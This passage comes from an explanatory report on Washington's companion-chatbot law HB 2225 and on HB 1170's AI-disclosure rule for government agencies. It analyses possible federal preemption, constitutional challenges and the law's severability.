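HB 1170 also includes a rule, added by the Senate, for government agencies that let the public interact with an AI system. The agency must tell each person, before or at the time of the interaction, that the system is AI. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, though the agency can provide it through a link to another page. The rule has no minimum number of users, so it covers even a small town's chatbot for questions about rubbish collection.

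Like HB 2225, the notice rule applies even when it's obvious that people are interacting with AI, but it doesn't require repeated reminders. The Association of Washington Cities' *Action needed* (2026) urged the House to reject the Senate's version as an "unfunded mandate", a duty that the state imposes on local governments without paying for it. The House accepted that version anyway. The section that lets the attorney general sue covers only the chapter containing the marking duties, and the legislature put the notice rule in a different chapter. HB 1170 therefore names nobody to enforce the notice rule and sets no penalty for an agency that omits the notice.

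## Could Congress, the president or the courts override it?

Congress could override HB 2225, and a court could strike down parts of it. The president can't do either alone, though a December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to sue states over AI laws and withhold some of their funding. Most of the federal bills proposed in 2026 would leave HB 2225 largely in place. The greater risk is a First Amendment challenge to the law's limits on what a chatbot may tell minors.

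### The president's order

An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, so it can't repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. President Trump's order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on December 16, also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If Washington's attorney general sued an operator in 2027, the operator couldn't use the order as a defence.

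The order also directed the US attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was given 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States with listed laws would lose some of their money from a federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies must consider whether to make grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law.

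The list was due about two weeks before Ferguson signed HB 2225 and was meant to cover existing laws, so a list published on time wouldn't have included the new law. But the task force can also challenge laws that aren't on the list.

The Federal Communications Commission must also consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could conflict with Washington's requirement to publish a count of crisis referrals, though it is doubtful that the commission's authority over communications extends to AI models.

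The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". That reasoning applies poorly to most of HB 2225, because the law requires a notice that the chatbot isn't human, which is true, and bars the chatbot from claiming to be human, which is false. It applies better to the rule on self-harm content, since a description of how to commit self-harm can be accurate.

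The order exempts child safety laws only in its section on the legislation the White House should recommend to Congress. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?* points out that the exemption doesn't limit the task force or the funding penalties, and the order's text supports that reading. The exemption also wouldn't clearly cover all of HB 2225, because the crisis protocol and the notices every three hours protect adults too.

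In March, the conservative news site Townhall (2026) predicted that the administration would "almost certainly" challenge HB 2225 in court. That seems too confident. The task force would need a legal ground, such as a conflict with federal regulations or an unlawful burden on interstate commerce, and the president's opposition to state regulation isn't one. The administration would also be challenging the kind of child protection that it promised to spare in its own legislative proposals.

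### The bills on advanced AI

Under a doctrine called preemption, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can include a clause in a federal law that displaces state laws on a whole subject. Without such a clause, courts usually displace a state law only if a company can't obey both laws or if the state law obstructs the federal one.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would leave in place state laws on the use or deployment of AI, general state laws and the common law right to sue, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section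 Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

HB 2225 fits within those exceptions. It regulates companies that make chatbots available, not the development of models. It is enforced through the Consumer Protection Act, which applies to businesses generally. A family's negligence suit over a child's death would also survive.

An operator could argue that stopping its model from flirting with a 14-year-old would require retraining it, and that training is development. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the draft raises questions about where development ends and deployment begins. But HB 2225 doesn't require retraining, and an operator could use a filter instead.

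The draft is a greater threat to HB 1170, which is modeled on California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942). Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office lists the watermarking part of SB 942 among the laws the draft would preempt.

On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk at companies that build the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These subjects barely overlap with HB 2225. The June draft defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, so one user's conversation about suicide wouldn't qualify.

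A Senate proposal is harder to assess because its negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their bill would require developers to design the most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks, let the federal government block unsafe ones, and override state AI laws.

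The effect on HB 2225 would depend on which state laws the federal bill overrode. If it overrode only laws on catastrophic risk, HB 2225 would be unaffected. If it overrode every state AI law that applies to the largest developers, HB 2225 could stop applying to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but still apply to small romance apps.

### The bills on children and chatbots

The KIDS Act, which passed the House in June 2026, overlaps with HB 2225 more directly. The version a House committee approved in March included the SAFE BOTs Act, according to the Office of Rep. Erin Houchin's *Houchin Bills to Protect Children from AI Dangers* (2026). SAFE BOTs would require companies to tell minors they are talking to an AI, give them a crisis hotline if they mention suicide or self-harm, and prompt them to take breaks, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup Recap* (2026).

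The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the bill's revised text of June 22 overrides only state laws that conflict with it and preserves those that give greater protection. Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval* adds that the bill omits language preempting state AI laws. HB 2225 would probably survive almost intact, since its basic protections are similar to the bill's and it adds hourly notices and limits on manipulation.

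An operator could still dispute whether a particular rule gives "greater" protection. For example, it could cite Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's warning that reminders may distress isolated users, and argue that hourly notices protect children less well than occasional ones.

Some senators objected even to this limited preemption. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, said the Senate didn't want to block lawsuits like California's recent social media cases, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Richard Blumenthal wanted no preemption at all. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, responded that the clause was meant to ensure states could pass and enforce stronger laws. A competing Senate bill also made the package's future uncertain, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

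The GUARD Act would go further than HB 2225 by barring minors from AI companions. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), in its May 11 committee version, would require companies to freeze each existing companion account until they verified that its user was an adult. A birth date alone wouldn't be enough, so a 15-year-old couldn't get in by typing a false one. Each violation could cost a company up to $250,000.

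The bill would also require every public chatbot to tell users regularly that it doesn't provide medical or psychological services, a warning HB 2225 doesn't require.

The GUARD Act wouldn't affect any state law "at least as protective" of chatbot users as it is. HB 2225 as a whole might fail that test because it lets minors use companions. If a court compared the two laws rule by rule, Washington's crisis protocol and timed notices would pass. The federal bill has no crisis protocol, and its notice that a chatbot isn't human is required only at the start of a conversation.

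Failing the test wouldn't automatically invalidate HB 2225, because the federal bill has no clause that preempts weaker state laws. A company could obey both by keeping minors out and following Washington's rules for everyone else.

| Proposal | Stage reached | Likely effect on HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | House discussion draft, June 2026 | Little or none |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Little or none |
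| Senate draft | Under negotiation, with no text published by mid-September 2026 | Unknown |
| KIDS Act | Passed by the House, June 2026 | Most or all of it survives |
| GUARD Act | Reported by a Senate committee, May 2026 | Probably survives, alongside a federal ban on companions for minors |

*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that by mid-September, Congress had almost no chance of acting on AI before the midterm elections. Democrats then won both chambers and will take control in January. Bills that haven't become law lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after HB 2225 takes effect, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

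In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Trump could veto a bill that left too much power with the states, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. Democrats might therefore have to accept some preemption of state law in exchange for federal protections.

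### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The First Amendment limits a state's power to restrict or compel speech, but courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbots' words deserved the same protection as dialogue in films or video games.

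In May 2025, Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, because the company had compared chatbots with other media without adequately explaining why words assembled by a language model were expression. She didn't rule that the output wasn't speech either, and the case settled before trial. Her decision doesn't bind courts in Washington.

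A state can argue that nobody chose or intended a particular sentence a chatbot produced. An operator can respond that it expresses itself by designing the character and training the model. An argument based on users' rights is harder for the state to answer, because a reader can learn from a sentence or enjoy it no matter who or what wrote it.

If a chatbot's output isn't speech, the law's limits on it are ordinary product regulation and will probably survive a court challenge. Otherwise, the state must justify each rule separately. It must justify the notices in either case, because they require the company itself to tell users something.

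### Notices and published protocols

A state can require a business to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about its service if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and isn't unduly burdensome. The Supreme Court established that test in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. A notice that a chatbot isn't human seems to meet this test easily.

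An operator could object that the notice interrupts the product, like a law making novelists print "this is fiction" every fifty pages. It could also argue that the notice corrects no real misunderstanding. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against California's notice for unlicensed pregnancy centres partly because the state hadn't shown more than a hypothetical harm. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that nearly all adults recognised a chatbot without a label would support this second argument.

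Legislators made this objection easier to raise when they dropped the original condition that a reasonable person would be misled. The state could respond that the notice is brief and is meant partly to limit children's emotional dependence. The notices are still among the parts of the law most likely to survive.

Washington also has a strong case for barring a chatbot from claiming to be human when a user sincerely asks, because a state can stop businesses from misleading customers about what they are buying. Its case is weaker when the chatbot is playing a character in a story that the user knows is fiction.

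The duty to publish a crisis protocol and a referral count is a little more vulnerable to a legal challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Washington, blocked part of a California law on social media reports. That law required companies to explain how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court considered this a demand for opinions on controversial subjects. Washington's law instead requires a number and a description of the company's safety procedures, which are closer to plain facts.

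### Limits on what chatbots tell minors

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to rules that depend on what speech conveys. The state must then show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The limits on suggestive dialogue and excessive praise depend on what the chatbot says, so they would probably face strict scrutiny if chatbot output is speech.

The limit on sexually explicit content has the best support. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court let states keep minors from getting sexual material that is obscene for them. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify users' ages. But the limit on "suggestive dialogue" is much more vulnerable, because the term can include innuendo that wouldn't be obscene even for a child.

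*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is the most difficult precedent for Washington. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from children. It also found that California's studies showed correlation at best. HB 2225's findings cite no studies, and the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues on manipulative farewells tested only adults.

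The state's best response is that the listed techniques are sales tactics or product features. That argument is strong when a chatbot asks a child to buy a gift to keep their friendship, because the chatbot is proposing a purchase. It is also fairly strong when an app feigns distress to stop a user from deleting an account. It is much less convincing for praise, which people are free to lavish on children.

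The Ninth Circuit has shown some willingness to separate product design from speech. In September 2025, it refused to block most of a California law that restricts personalised social media feeds for minors. It did block a rule that hid "like" counts from minors by default, because that rule singled out particular content. Washington could compare its manipulation rules to the feed restrictions, but the comparison is difficult because the manipulation rules depend on the words a child reads.

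HB 2225 could also be challenged as too vague. A law can violate the constitutional right to due process if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and courts demand more precision when a rule affects speech. In February, the Reason Foundation asked legislators for "testable" requirements based on concrete product features, which would have made the law easier to follow and defend. The clearest problem is the term "excessive praise", which is both vague and based on content.

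Even a vague term has clear cases, such as a chatbot mimicking a romantic partnership by calling a 13-year-old "my love" every night. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that anyone challenging an entire law on free speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. An operator may therefore have a better chance if it contests a single rule or waits until someone sues it over a particular chatbot reply.

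### The crisis protocol

The duties to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to a hotline would probably survive a court challenge, because detection is a safety procedure and a hotline number is factual. The rule on content that encourages self-harm or describes how to commit it is more likely to be struck down, partly because it applies to adults and has no exception for fiction or research.

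In 2014, the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled in the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse who had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves. The court held that the state couldn't ban encouraging or advising suicide in general terms, but could ban assisting it, even when the assistance consisted of words. A court that followed this reasoning might uphold Washington's rule for a chatbot that gives instructions to a suicidal person but reject it for a novel's description of self-harm.

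But that ruling concerned a criminal law and a human speaker, and it doesn't bind Washington's courts. HB 2225 also requires only reasonable measures, so an operator might comply without blocking every such novel.

### Section 230 and interstate commerce

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided, such as a user's post on a forum. It is a weaker defence for a chatbot because the operator's own system writes the replies. A platform such as Character.AI could argue that users wrote its characters' instructions, but the model would still have written what the child read.

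The dormant Commerce Clause is a constitutional doctrine that stops states from favouring local businesses or placing clearly excessive burdens on interstate trade. HB 2225 treats Seattle and California companies alike and applies only to operators with users in Washington. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork sold in the state, even though the rules mostly affected farmers elsewhere. An operator could point to the cost of following many different state laws, but would struggle to show that the burden of Washington's notices and protocols far outweighs their benefits.

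### What would survive a partial defeat

If a court holds one provision of HB 2225 invalid, or one application of a provision, the law's severability clause keeps the rest in force. A court could therefore strike "excessive praise" and leave the other seven techniques, or protect fictional characters while still forbidding a chatbot to deceive someone who sincerely asks whether it is human.

Washington courts treat a severability clause as strong evidence of what legislators wanted, but they also ask whether the remaining parts can work alone. The notices and the crisis protocol could work without the list of techniques. But every duty relies on the definition of a companion chatbot, so if a court found "able to sustain a relationship" too vague to enforce, the clause could save very little.

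A company that wanted a ruling before anyone sued it would normally ask a federal court to stop the attorney general from enforcing the law. Even if the company won, the court's order wouldn't ordinarily bind private plaintiffs. A parent who had lost money could still sue under the Consumer Protection Act, and the company would have to make its constitutional argument again.
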